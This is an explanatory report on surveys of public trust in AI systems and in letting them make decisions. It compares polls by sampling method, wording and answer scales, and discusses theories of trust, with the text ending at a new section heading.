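# Public trust in AI systems that make decisions for people, and how it relates to prior use of AI tools

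## What the surveys ask and whom they ask

Pollsters and psychologists ask how much people trust language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to inform them, act in their interests or make decisions for them. They often ask about doctors, officials or friends too, so that respondents rate AI against a human alternative. Trust here means a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's conduct, based on expectations about its competence and intentions. It differs from use, because people use tools they do not trust, and from delegation, which means letting a system settle a matter or adopting its answer with little or no checking.

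Two results from this research seem hard to reconcile. *How the World Lives with AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers views on AI from many countries, reported that 37% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, from Rutgers University, reported that fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on a loan, a job application or a prisoner's parole.

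The two questions measure different things. Someone who agrees that AI could decide better than politicians is comparing how well each would decide, and may agree only because they have a low opinion of politicians. Someone who lets AI make the final call gives it the power to approve, change or refuse a decision before it takes effect. A person can expect a system to make good decisions and still want a human who can overrule it. The two teams also asked about different kinds of decisions and surveyed different populations.

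### Decisions for me, about me and for everyone

A decision "for me" is one that the respondent has full authority to make alone, such as a purchase. The respondent can set a price limit before delegating it and can usually take the task back. A bad choice mostly harms the person who delegated it.

A decision "about me" is made by an institution, such as a bank granting a loan or a parole board releasing a prisoner. The applicant never had the power to decide, so a question about AI in lending is about whether the loan officer or the AI system should judge, and whether anyone will hear an appeal. A decision "for everyone", such as a law or a town budget, binds people who did not agree to it. Each voter holds only a small share of the authority, so no voter can give AI the whole decision without also giving away other people's shares.

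The Rutgers question asks about loans, jobs and parole, which are decisions about individuals. The Collective Intelligence Project's statement is about decisions that affect everyone, since representatives pass laws and budgets, although the words "on their behalf" might suggest a personal errand. A person's willingness to let software buy train tickets would not show how they would respond to either.

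Whether people trust AI to make decisions for them became a practical question once AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as booking or paying, began to act for users. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes personal agents moving from pilots into deployment. In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly over handing decisions to AI after Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, think humanity should do so in many cases. Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will.

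### Probability samples and volunteers

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the population, so each member has a known chance of selection. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, used such a sample for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In November 2025 it questioned 1,090 adults from AmeriSpeak, its randomly selected panel of US residents. Interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll instead call random landline and mobile numbers. They reached 1,562 adults for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and 1,397 for a second poll of the same title in March 2026. The university published a third in September 2026.

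An opt-in sample consists of volunteers. Members of an online panel see available studies and can join one until its places run out. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults this way for *Large Language Models in the UK*, using Prolific, which runs such a panel. The Collective Intelligence Project also uses Prolific to recruit about 1,000 people for each round of its Global Dialogues survey. Rutgers obtained its 5,154 respondents from the market research firm PureSpectrum.

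Researchers use quotas to balance the mix of volunteers in advance, for instance by closing the study to young men once enough have joined. Afterwards, they use weights to correct any remaining imbalance. If a group makes up 30% of the population but only 15% of the sample, each member's answers count double. Pollsters weight probability samples too, because many of the people they select never answer. Rutgers set quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, then weighted for these as well as education, internet use and whether respondents live in urban, suburban or rural areas.

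Neither technique corrects for a difference that the researchers did not adjust for. Enock and Margetts matched their sample to the British population by age, gender and region, and they call it nationally representative. But 92.7% of their respondents had used a language model at least once, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. Almost 59% had a university degree, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Enock and Margetts warn that people on Prolific are probably more familiar with AI than the general public. This is a serious problem for a study of trust because frequent users trust AI more than other people do, so a sample with too many of them will overstate average trust. The comparison between frequent and infrequent users within the sample is less affected.

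Global Dialogues is the least like an ordinary poll. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a group discussion platform, where participants deliberate on the issues as well as answer questions. Prolific reports that the project translates its questions into seven languages and uses recruitment quotas to approximate the make-up of the world's population. In *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project called the result "a representative sample of the globe". Its account of the ninth round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, is more careful and a better guide. It says that the exercise is not a nationally representative poll and that participants are mostly urban and digitally engaged, with 67% of them under 35. People who set aside up to an hour to discuss AI may also answer differently from people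 polled by phone.

### What a margin of error covers

A margin of error indicates how far a sample's percentage may differ from the population's by chance. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 50%. Weighting normally widens the margin, because a respondent who counts double adds twice the chance variation. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance, and the margin grows with its square root. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same precision.

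The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* reports a US survey of 1,320 people from June and July 2026, with a margin of error of ±3.48 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±2.7 points. The survey's design effect was 1.67, and multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67, about 1.29, gives approximately the published margin. The survey therefore has the precision of a simple random sample of about 790 people.

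Published margins of error do not always include this correction. Quinnipiac reported ±2.5 points for April 2025 and ±3.3 for March 2026, and mentioned the design effect only in the later release. The earlier figure is what the simple formula gives for 1,562 people, so most of the apparent loss of precision between the two polls comes from a change in how the margin was calculated.

Global Dialogues surveys are much less precise about world opinion than their sample sizes suggest. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, a paper from within the Collective Intelligence Project, Hadfield (2026) compared the participants in seven rounds with the world's population by combinations of country, gender and age. Gender balance was almost perfect, but about 66% of the sample's weight was in the wrong combinations. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, because 1,000 people cannot fill some 2,700 combinations.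 After allowing for unequal weights and gaps in coverage, Hadfield found that a typical round of about 1,075 people is only as precise as a sample of 189 for estimates about the world. The simple formula gives a margin of error of ±3 points for 1,075 people and ±7 for 189. In *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project reported that the share of people who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives rose slightly across three rounds between March and August 2025. A slight rise is well within ±7 points, so it is no evidence that world opinion changed.

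Even the wider margin does not account for the largest concern about volunteers. Hadfield points out that estimates can remain biased when the people within each demographic group are not a random selection of that group. Young urban Kenyans who join Prolific may differ from those who do not, and weighting by age or country will not reveal the difference. For the same reason, the size of the Rutgers survey is only limited reassurance. The formula would give a margin of about 1.4 points for its 5,154 respondents, but they were not a random sample.

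### How the wording moves the answer

An agree/disagree item has respondents judge a single statement. Some respondents tend to agree regardless of the content, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence, which can inflate agreement. The format also does not show what people would choose if they had alternatives. A forced-choice question lists the alternatives and requires respondents to choose one.

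The ninth round of Global Dialogues included both an agreement question and a multiple-choice question. In the first, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them and 8.4% chose a human who does, while 49.7% preferred an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. The same sample answered both questions, so recruitment cannot explain the gap. Format explains only part of it, because the first question was about who would decide well and the second was about who should decide.

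Answer scales matter as much. NORC asked Americans how much they trust information from AI and offered "a lot of trust", "some trust", "not much trust" and "no trust at all". Half chose one of the first two, mostly "some trust". In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked how much of the time people think they can trust such information. Only 21% answered "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", while 49% said "only some of the time". Both organisations used US probability samples, taken four months apart. A person with moderate confidence in AI is counted as trusting in NORC's summary but as doubtful in Quinnipiac's, and this is enough to produce the gap between 50% and 21% even if opinions were the same.

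What people understand by "AI" varies with a survey's wording and their own experience. Quinnipiac's interviewers introduced it as technology that lets computers do human tasks, including making decisions. Enock and Margetts asked about "AI chatbots" and described them with examples. Gallup, which polls in more than 140 countries, expects to find large groups who have heard of AI but never used it. These people have to answer based on AI's reputation, whereas daily users can also recall mistakes it made recently.

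Reports also sometimes match a published figure to the wrong question. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* covers the fourth round of Global Dialogues, in which 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions than government representatives. *Democracy and AI* gives 58% as the share who agreed with the statement about better decisions. The organisation's other reports put agreement with that statement at about 37%, so the 58% almost certainly belongs to the question about trust.

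The table lists the five recurring sources and their questions, including those about prior use (how often, for how long or for which tasks a respondent has used AI).

| Source | Dates and size | Recruitment | Question on trust or deciding | Question on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, Global Dialogues | Repeated rounds of about 1,000 people, including March, May and August 2025 | Volunteers from Prolific, with quotas; 50 to 70 countries | Trust in chatbots to act in one's best interests; agreement that AI could make better decisions than representatives | How often people use AI, and for what |
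| NORC | 7–9 November 2025; 1,090 US adults | Probability panel | "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" | Daily, weekly, occasional or no use, in private life and at work |
| Enock and Margetts | December 2025; 2,002 UK adults | Volunteers from Prolific, matched on age, gender and region | Trust in the accuracy of six sources on six topics, from "not at all" to "very much"; each person rated two topics | Ever used; how often; for how long; for which purposes |
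| Rutgers, National AI Opinion Monitor | 5 July–1 August 2026; 5,154 US adults | Online volunteers, with quotas and weights | Whether AI should make the final call, only assist or play no part in hiring, loans, parole and similar decisions | Any use of a major AI tool; daily use; use at work |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 3–7 April 2025, 1,562 US adults; 19–23 March 2026, 1,397; September 2026 | Random telephone numbers | How much of the time one can trust information from AI (2025 and March 2026); trust in the leaders of AI companies (September 2026) | How often (2025); a list of eight activities (March 2026) |

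### Odds ratios

Studies that relate trust to use often report an odds ratio, which readers easily mistake for a ratio of percentages. The odds of an answer are the number of people who give it divided by the number who do not. Suppose 80 of 100 frequent users trust AI, so their odds of trusting it are 80/20, or 4. If 50 of 100 other people trust it, their odds are 50/50, or 1. The odds ratio is then 4, but the share who trust AI is only 1.6 times as high among frequent users (80% against 50%).

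An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two groups' shares only when few people give the answer. If 5% of the comparison group trusted AI, an odds ratio of 4 would mean that about 17% of frequent users did, or 3.5 times the share. If 50% of the comparison group trusted AI, four times that share would be an impossible 200%.

Enock and Margetts describe people who use language models at least weekly as "between 3.27 and 4.54 times more likely" than everyone else to trust information from them. These figures, which vary by topic, are ratios of odds rather than probabilities. They come from logistic regressions that control for age, gender, education and political orientation. Because majorities of the whole sample trusted language models on five of the six topics, the difference in percentages is much smaller than the quoted phrase suggests.

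## What it means to trust an AI system, and how a question captures it

The definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a management paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). By this definition, a person who trusts expects the other party to do something important for them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Vulnerability means having something to lose, so a survey question that mentions no stakes measures something weaker than trust in this sense.

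The definition distinguishes trust from behavior that resembles it. An employee may cooperate with a distrusted colleague because a manager would punish any betrayal. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but staff will not risk bringing it. Someone who lets an AI agent book a hotel room need not trust it much if cancellation is free, since that removes most of the risk.

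Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three qualities that people perceive in the other party. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. One quality can be high while another is low. A knowledgeable, honest mentor who feels no attachment to an employee might report the employee's confessed mistakes to the company. A chatbot could give accurate answers and still steer users towards its owner's products.

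Most survey questions about trust in AI concern one of these qualities. A question about accuracy measures perceived ability, one about "my best interests" measures perceived benevolence, and one about whether a company does "what is right" measures perceived integrity. Questions about willingness come closer to measuring trust itself. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), for example, reported that more than half of people globally are unwilling to trust AI.

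People also differ in how readily they trust anyone. Mayer and colleagues argue that this propensity matters most before a person has any information about the other party. The answers of people who have never used AI therefore probably depend on both their temperament and AI's reputation.

### Reliance and calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), applied these ideas to machines such as autopilots. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, in this case reliance, if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or the effort outweighs the benefit.

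Lee and See replace ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, so any good or bad intentions are theirs.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. A survey measures how much people trust AI, but not how reliable the systems are. Whether a ten-point rise in trust is good or bad news depends on whether the systems have become more reliable.

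Calibration also depends on the task. Someone who trusts a language model equally on famous battles and on doses of a rare drug has trust of low "functional specificity", in Lee and See's terms. Philosophers similarly treat trust as a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) did not specify X when it asked, "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" Two people with identical opinions of AI can therefore give different answers because one was thinking of recipes and the other of policing.

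### The objection that people can only rely on machines

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by what people feel when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits rather than his goodwill towards them. For Baier, trust depends on the other's goodwill, so its failure can be a betrayal.

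On this view, a language model is like Kant's walk. If it has no goodwill, it cannot betray anyone, and people who say they trust it are either confused or mean only that it usually works. Mayer and colleagues' definition gives this objection some support because it limits trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition".

One reply is that many people do perceive AI this way. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, reported that 36.3% of participants in its Global Dialogues survey had had moments when an AI seemed genuinely conscious or understanding. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that 65% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. If an AI system could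 be responsible in that sense, it could also betray someone. But only 20% of the same sample thought these systems can tell right from wrong, so many respondents probably meant that somebody should answer for the harm, and had no view about the software's character.

Lee and See base their reply on studies, not on how people imagine machines. In these studies, people's attitude towards automation could be measured consistently and affected how much they relied on it. That makes the attitude worth studying whether or not a philosopher would call it trust. Where goodwill matters, a system's designers can have it or lack it.

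This answers the objection for questions about accuracy, where goodwill hardly matters, but less well for questions about "my best interests". Respondents may all say that a chatbot acts in their interests, whether they believe it cares about them, think the company designed it well, or have just found it helpful.

### Cases where trust and reliance separate

An office worker who pastes a chatbot's answers into reports unread because checking is tedious relies on the chatbot completely and, in the sense used here, delegates to it. But the worker may not trust it at all, since they may expect errors and have decided to accept them rather than spend time checking. A researcher who measured trust by how rarely people check would count this worker among the most trusting.

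People's attitudes toward automation are also a poor guide to how well they check it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman began by measuring how complacent people were about automation in general. The more complacent participants detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for the less complacent.

A second user thinks a chatbot's answers are accurate but believes the company behind it cares only about money. This user sees high ability but low benevolence, and will count as trusting in a poll about information and as distrustful in a poll about AI companies. Both results are correct because the polls measure different parts of trust in AI.

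A patient may also accept an AI system's diagnosis but want a doctor to decide on the treatment. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI tool alone, 14% chose a human alone and 81% chose both. Respondents who accepted the premise that the tool was more accurate had no reason to doubt its ability, but they could still want a doctor to catch the remaining errors, explain the result and take responsibility for it. Some may have rejected the premise, and the poll cannot show how many. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the answers as a sign of the lack of trust in AI found throughout the poll, but the question cannot establish that.

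The same combination appears outside medicine. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that chatbots ranked second to family doctors for trust in one round of Global Dialogues. Yet around eight in ten participants preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this made the systems slower.

### What each question asks people to trust

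NORC and Quinnipiac ask about information from AI, so their questions are about trusting AI to be accurate. Global Dialogues asks whether chatbots act in the respondent's own best interests, while Rutgers asks whether AI acts in the public interest. These interests can conflict. For example, an AI system that helped each customer avoid tax would serve its users but not the public. Other questions concern the people who deploy AI. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reported that 40% of UK adults trust the public sector to use AI responsibly. A respondent could answer that question based only on their opinion of the government.

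The best evidence that these differences matter comes from the survey by Eom and colleagues, in which people rated their agreement with several statements about generative AI on a seven-point scale. Almost half agreed that it can produce reliable content, fewer than three in ten that its makers designed it to operate in the public's best interest, and just over a fifth that it can make the right decisions without human supervision. Because the same people rated every statement on the same scale, neither recruitment nor answer format can explain the gap of more than 26 points between the first and last results.

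| Source | Whom or what people are to trust | To do what | Share who trust or agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025 | AI | Provide information | 50% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | AI | Generate information | 21% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Generative AI | Produce reliable content | 48.8% |
| Agnew, Global Dialogues | AI chatbots | Act in the respondent's best interests | 56.6% |
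| Rutgers, July–August 2026 | AI | Act in the public interest | 46% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Generative AI | Operate in the public's best interest | 28.9% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Generative AI | Make the right decisions without supervision | 22.3% |
| Horton, December 2025 | The UK public sector | Use AI responsibly | 40% |
| Agnew, Global Dialogues | AI companies | Do what is right | 34.6% |
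| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | Not stated | 24% |

Two US surveys in the table asked about the public interest and found trust levels of 46% and 28.9%. Eom and colleagues offered a neutral midpoint, which 29.5% of their respondents chose. Rutgers counted milder answers as trust. Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* describes the first wave, in which trusting AI "a fair amount" was enough. The Rutgers question also referred to AI in general rather than generative AI.

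People's answers about whether AI will act in the public interest seem to depend on politics as well as on the technology. Between late 2024 and August 2026, Rutgers found that the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Both groups had access to the same products throughout, so a change in whom people associate with AI could more easily explain these opposite shifts than a change in how well the systems work. Neither shift was visible in the national figure, which stayed at about 46% because the two cancelled out.

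### Trust in chatbots and in their makers

Participants in Global Dialogues trust chatbots far more than the companies that make them. According to Agnew, 56.6% trusted AI chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, while 34.6% trusted AI companies and 36.9% distrusted them. About 28% did neither in each case, so trust was higher for chatbots by almost the same amount that distrust was lower. Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* puts trust in chatbots at 50%, and Tech and Social Cohesion gives 58% for the fourth round, both still well above the share who trust AI companies.

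Question wording may account for part of the gap between trust in chatbots and trust in AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, but asked whether companies "do what is right". Someone who believed that a company served its customers well but treated its workers badly could consistently rate the chatbot higher. Respondents may also have pictured the chatbot they had chosen when they rated chatbots, and the whole industry when they rated companies.

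American polls show the gap less clearly. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 74% of US adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29% "not so much" and 45% none), while 24% had some (21%) or a lot (3%). In March, 21% had told Quinnipiac that they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. On those totals, Americans trust the tool no more than the people in charge of it. However, 45% had no trust in the leaders, while only 27% said that they could hardly ever trust the information. Both comparisons are rough because the two questions used different answer scales. Trust in leaders may also differ from trust in companies, since people may dislike a chief executive whose firm they think competent.

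The Global Dialogues gap offers evidence about what people mean when they say a chatbot acts in their interests. If they judged its purpose by its designers' intentions, as Lee and See's account suggests, trust in chatbots should be closer to trust in companies. They more likely judge it by their own experience of getting useful answers. The Collective Intelligence Project offers a similar interpretation, which it calls an intuition, that people respond to consistent responsiveness and reliability. Lee and See warn that trust based only on reliable performance is more fragile than trust based on understanding motives. If they are right, people who trust a chatbot but not its maker could quickly lose trust in the chatbot after a serious failure.

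### Scales with several items

Psychologists prefer to measure an attitude with several questions and average the answers. In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the best-known scales for measuring trust in automated systems. They collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, had other people rate these words, and grouped related ones. The result was 12 statements about a particular system, each of which users rate on a seven-point scale. Some express trust ("The system is reliable") and others distrust ("The system is deceptive"). Agreeing with a distrust statement lowers the score, so a person who agrees with everything does not score as highly trusting.

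More recently, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, adapted an established measure of message credibility to study answers that language models write for search engines. Participants rated whether a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, with "biased" counting against it. This measures trust in one answer, not in the system that wrote it.

To validate such a scale, researchers first check that its items give consistent results, usually with Cronbach's alpha. For k items on a common scale with an average correlation of r between them, alpha is k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), which approaches 1 as the items agree more closely or increase in number. Li and Aral obtained alphas above 0.87 on every search task. With five items, an alpha of 0.87 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.57.

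Five near-synonyms for "accurate" would also give a high alpha, so consistency does not show that the items measure trust. Researchers therefore use factor analysis to test whether a single underlying factor can account for the answers. Each item's loading is its correlation with that factor when both are standardised. All of Li and Aral's loadings exceeded the 0.4 cutoff they adopted. That cutoff is lenient, because at 0.4 the factor explains only 16% of an item's variance (0.4 squared). A stronger test is whether people with high scores behave differently from people with low scores.

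Polls on trust in AI mostly use one question, which makes them less precise about individuals. If the five questions in Li and Aral's scale were equally good, each alone would have a reliability of about 0.57, compared with 0.87 for the set. Random error weakens a correlation by multiplying it by the square root of the measure's reliability. If the true correlation between trust and use were 0.50 and use were measured perfectly, researchers would find a correlation of 0.47 with all five questions and 0.38 with one. Single-question polls are therefore likely to understate how closely trust is related to use, although random error affects their population averages much less.

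A single question also can't show why trust changed. In the Rutgers surveys, Democrats went from trusting AI more than Republicans did to trusting it less. Separate questions on ability, benevolence and integrity could have shown whether Democrats had come to doubt the technology itself or the motives behind it.

### Agreement, answer labels and the word "AI"

Pairs of opposed statements give a rough idea of how much acquiescence affects surveys about AI. Eom and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that the use of AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, and whether they agreed that it will make life worse. Someone who agrees with the first statement should disagree with the second. But 45.4% agreed that AI will make life better, while only 34.6% disagreed that it will make life worse. Similarly, 34.9% agreed that it will make life worse, while only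 25.9% disagreed that it will make life better. Agreement with each statement was therefore 9 to 11 percentage points higher than disagreement with its opposite.

Not all of that is acquiescence, because a person can reasonably expect AI to improve life in some ways and harm it in others. But it suggests how far agreement with a single statement may overstate an opinion. If Global Dialogues asked half its sample whether representatives make better decisions than AI could, the answers would show how much of the 37% agreement with the reverse statement depends on the wording.

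Answer labels can have a larger effect, as the gap between NORC's 50% and Quinnipiac's 21% illustrates. If Quinnipiac had grouped its middle answer, "only some of the time", with the higher ones, as NORC did with "some trust", it could have reported that 70% of Americans trust information from AI at least some of the time. The most trusting answers were almost equally rare, with 5% choosing "a lot of trust" in NORC's poll and 3% choosing "almost all of the time" in Quinnipiac's. In September, Quinnipiac did count "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies as trust.

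Frequency labels can also make an accurate judgment look like doubt. A user who has learned that a language model is dependable on common topics and poor on obscure ones might accurately answer "only some of the time". Lee and See would call this well-calibrated trust, but Quinnipiac counts it as doubt in its summary. Amount labels such as "some trust" make it easier to express an overall feeling, but nobody can check them against a system's record.

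Answers also depend on what respondents take "AI" to mean. Eom and colleagues first described AI with examples that included self-driving cars, music recommendations, military programmes and law enforcement. They later described generative AI as a tool that creates text, images or music. Among the same people, 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 40.3% thought so of generative AI. A poll that doesn't define AI combines answers from people thinking of chatbots with answers from people thinking of weapons.

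Few respondents can precisely define AI themselves. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average, about what they would get by guessing between two options.

### How false references raise trust

Better wording can help a survey measure what people think more accurately, but it cannot show whether their trust is justified. Li and Aral tested this directly in a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. They recruited 4,927 people to represent US adults and showed them answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. They varied what surrounded the text to change its apparent credibility without changing what it said.

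Participants who saw the answers with references and links trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them. Li and Aral randomly made these references either valid or faulty. The faulty ones had links that were broken or led to sources the AI had invented, yet they raised trust as much as the valid ones. Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the results, but they did not trust the faulty versions less.

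Other additions also affected trust regardless of the answer's quality. Li and Aral displayed a randomly chosen percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. Percentages between 65% and 95% produced more trust than percentages between 5% and 35%. Coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in each passage reduced trust, even when some of it marked high confidence. A designer would therefore gain more trust in a search tool by adding references of any quality than by disclosing uncertainty.

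The effect of references was statistically significant for only three of the nine queries, those on jobs that AI might replace, civilian oversight of the police and government policy on inflation. The experiment also used a simulated search page, where participants had less reason to check what they read than someone deciding about their own vaccination. Participants trusted identical text less when they believed that AI had produced it, but this was the one finding whose significance changed when Li and Aral reanalysed the data with a method that makes fewer assumptions. The results for references and highlighting held up.

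Participants who reported more trust in AI answers clicked on more results and spent less time on each task. This supports the validity of the scale, because its scores correspond to a real difference in how people search. The more trusting participants also left themselves less time to notice that a source did not exist.

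## Trusted more than which humans?

A person can trust a chatbot more than a member of parliament and less than a doctor. The claim that people trust AI "more than humans" is therefore unclear unless it names the comparator, the person, group or source that respondents rate AI against. Changing the comparator can change the result even if opinions of AI stay the same. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 17% of Americans trust their government "to do what is right", and puts high trust in government at about 40% across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. If half the people in each place trusted AI, its lead over government would be 33 points in the US and about ten across the OECD.

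### Where chatbots rank

Global Dialogues participants say how much they trust various people and institutions to act in their best interests. In the Collective Intelligence Project's results for 2025, chatbots ranked above elected representatives, civil servants, corporations and faith leaders. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher.

Chatbots had a moderate lead over faith and community leaders. Agnew reported that 56.6% of participants trusted chatbots and 44.2% trusted these leaders. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, distrust of these leaders was 13.3 points higher than distrust of chatbots, which would put it at about 29%. The lead over politicians was much larger. Tech and Social Cohesion reported that in the fourth round, 58% trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted elected officials.

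| Rounds | Participants | Trust in chatbots and others | Agreed that AI could make better decisions than representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4, May 2025 | 1,058 | 58% trusted chatbots, 28% elected officials | 38% |
| Round 6, August 2025 | 1,032 | Chatbots second to family doctors; representatives and civil servants among the lowest | 38% |
| Rounds 3, 4 and 6 combined | 3,076 | 50% trusted chatbots, more than trusted elected officials or major corporations | 38% |
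| Seven rounds in the 2025 index | Over 6,000 | 55% trusted chatbots, fewer than trusted family doctors or public research institutions | 37% |

Agreement that AI could make better decisions has barely moved. The figures for trust in chatbots are harder to reconcile. If 58% trusted them in round 4 and the Collective Intelligence Project is right that 50% did across rounds 3, 4 and 6, the average for rounds 3 and 6 must have been about 46%, which would put trust 12 points higher in May than it was on average in March and August. It seems more likely that the project counted answers differently in different publications. The discrepancy matters because at 46%, chatbots would rank only about two points ahead of faith and community leaders.

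The question's wording also favours chatbots over politicians, because it asks who acts in "my" best interests. Representatives have to weigh one constituent's interests against everyone else's, for example when they raise that person's taxes to pay for other people's schools, and chatbots do not. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University quoted by CleanTechnica, points out that chatbots "focus entirely on one user" and are always available, while politicians often seem distant and self-interested. *Who do you trust more* (2025), from the internet reform group Project Liberty, calls the comparison between chatbots and elected officials "apples-to-oranges". A focus on the individual may help explain why family doctors, who also serve one person at a time, rank first. It cannot explain the whole ranking, because public research institutions rank above chatbots without serving anyone in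 particular.

### What the 58% counts

The most quoted claim from Global Dialogues is probably a misreading of the fourth-round result. In its summary of the 2025 index, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote that 58% of people "trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives", and CleanTechnica repeated this. But Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, published by the survey's recruiter, Prolific, reports that 58% trust their chatbots and 30% trust their representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion and Project Liberty also interpret the 58% this way. None of these last three sources describes a question that asked participants to choose between chatbots and politicians.

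The share of people who trust chatbots can differ greatly from the share who trust them more than representatives. If 58% of people trust chatbots and 28% trust representatives, the share who trust chatbots but not representatives could be anywhere from 30% to 58%, depending on how many people trust both. It is 30% if everyone who trusts representatives also trusts chatbots, and 58% if nobody trusts both.

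Someone who trusts both a chatbot and a representative might trust the chatbot more, and someone who distrusts both might distrust the representative more. To find the share of people who rank chatbots higher, an analyst would have to compare each participant's two answers, and that share could be near 58% only by coincidence.

Tech and Social Cohesion describes the gap between the 58% of people who trusted their chatbot and the 28% who trusted elected officials as "thirty percent more people". The difference is 30 percentage points, and about twice as many people trusted their chatbot.

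### Experts, friends and search engines

In a British survey, Enock and Margetts asked people to rate the accuracy of information on six topics from AI chatbots, experts on the topic, friends and family, online search, newspapers and television, and social media. The sources did not include politicians. On all six topics, respondents trusted chatbots less than experts and online search, but more than newspapers and television and much more than social media. They trusted friends and family more than chatbots on every topic except climate change.

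| Topic | Trust language models at least "somewhat" | Trust them "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health issues | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

Each respondent rated two topics, so about 670 people rated each one, and chance alone could shift a percentage by almost four points. Differences among the top four topics are therefore too small to mean much, but the drop for personal relationships is far larger than chance would produce. Even on that topic, language models still ranked above newspapers and television, though few people expect marriage advice from a newspaper.

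The sample is biased towards regular users, and one with fewer of them would probably rate language models lower. Experts and online search would still rank above language models, but language models might lose their lead over newspapers and television. For the same reason, the Global Dialogues finding that people trust family doctors more than chatbots is more reliable than its finding that they trust chatbots more than faith leaders.

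Online search is also no longer entirely separate from AI. Enock and Margetts note that search engines now show AI-generated summaries, so some respondents who rated search highly may have been rating text from a language model. They also caution that people do not always consult the source they trust most. A tenant may trust a solicitor far more than a chatbot but still ask the chatbot, because it answers at once and the solicitor charges by the hour.

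### Do people want AI to govern?

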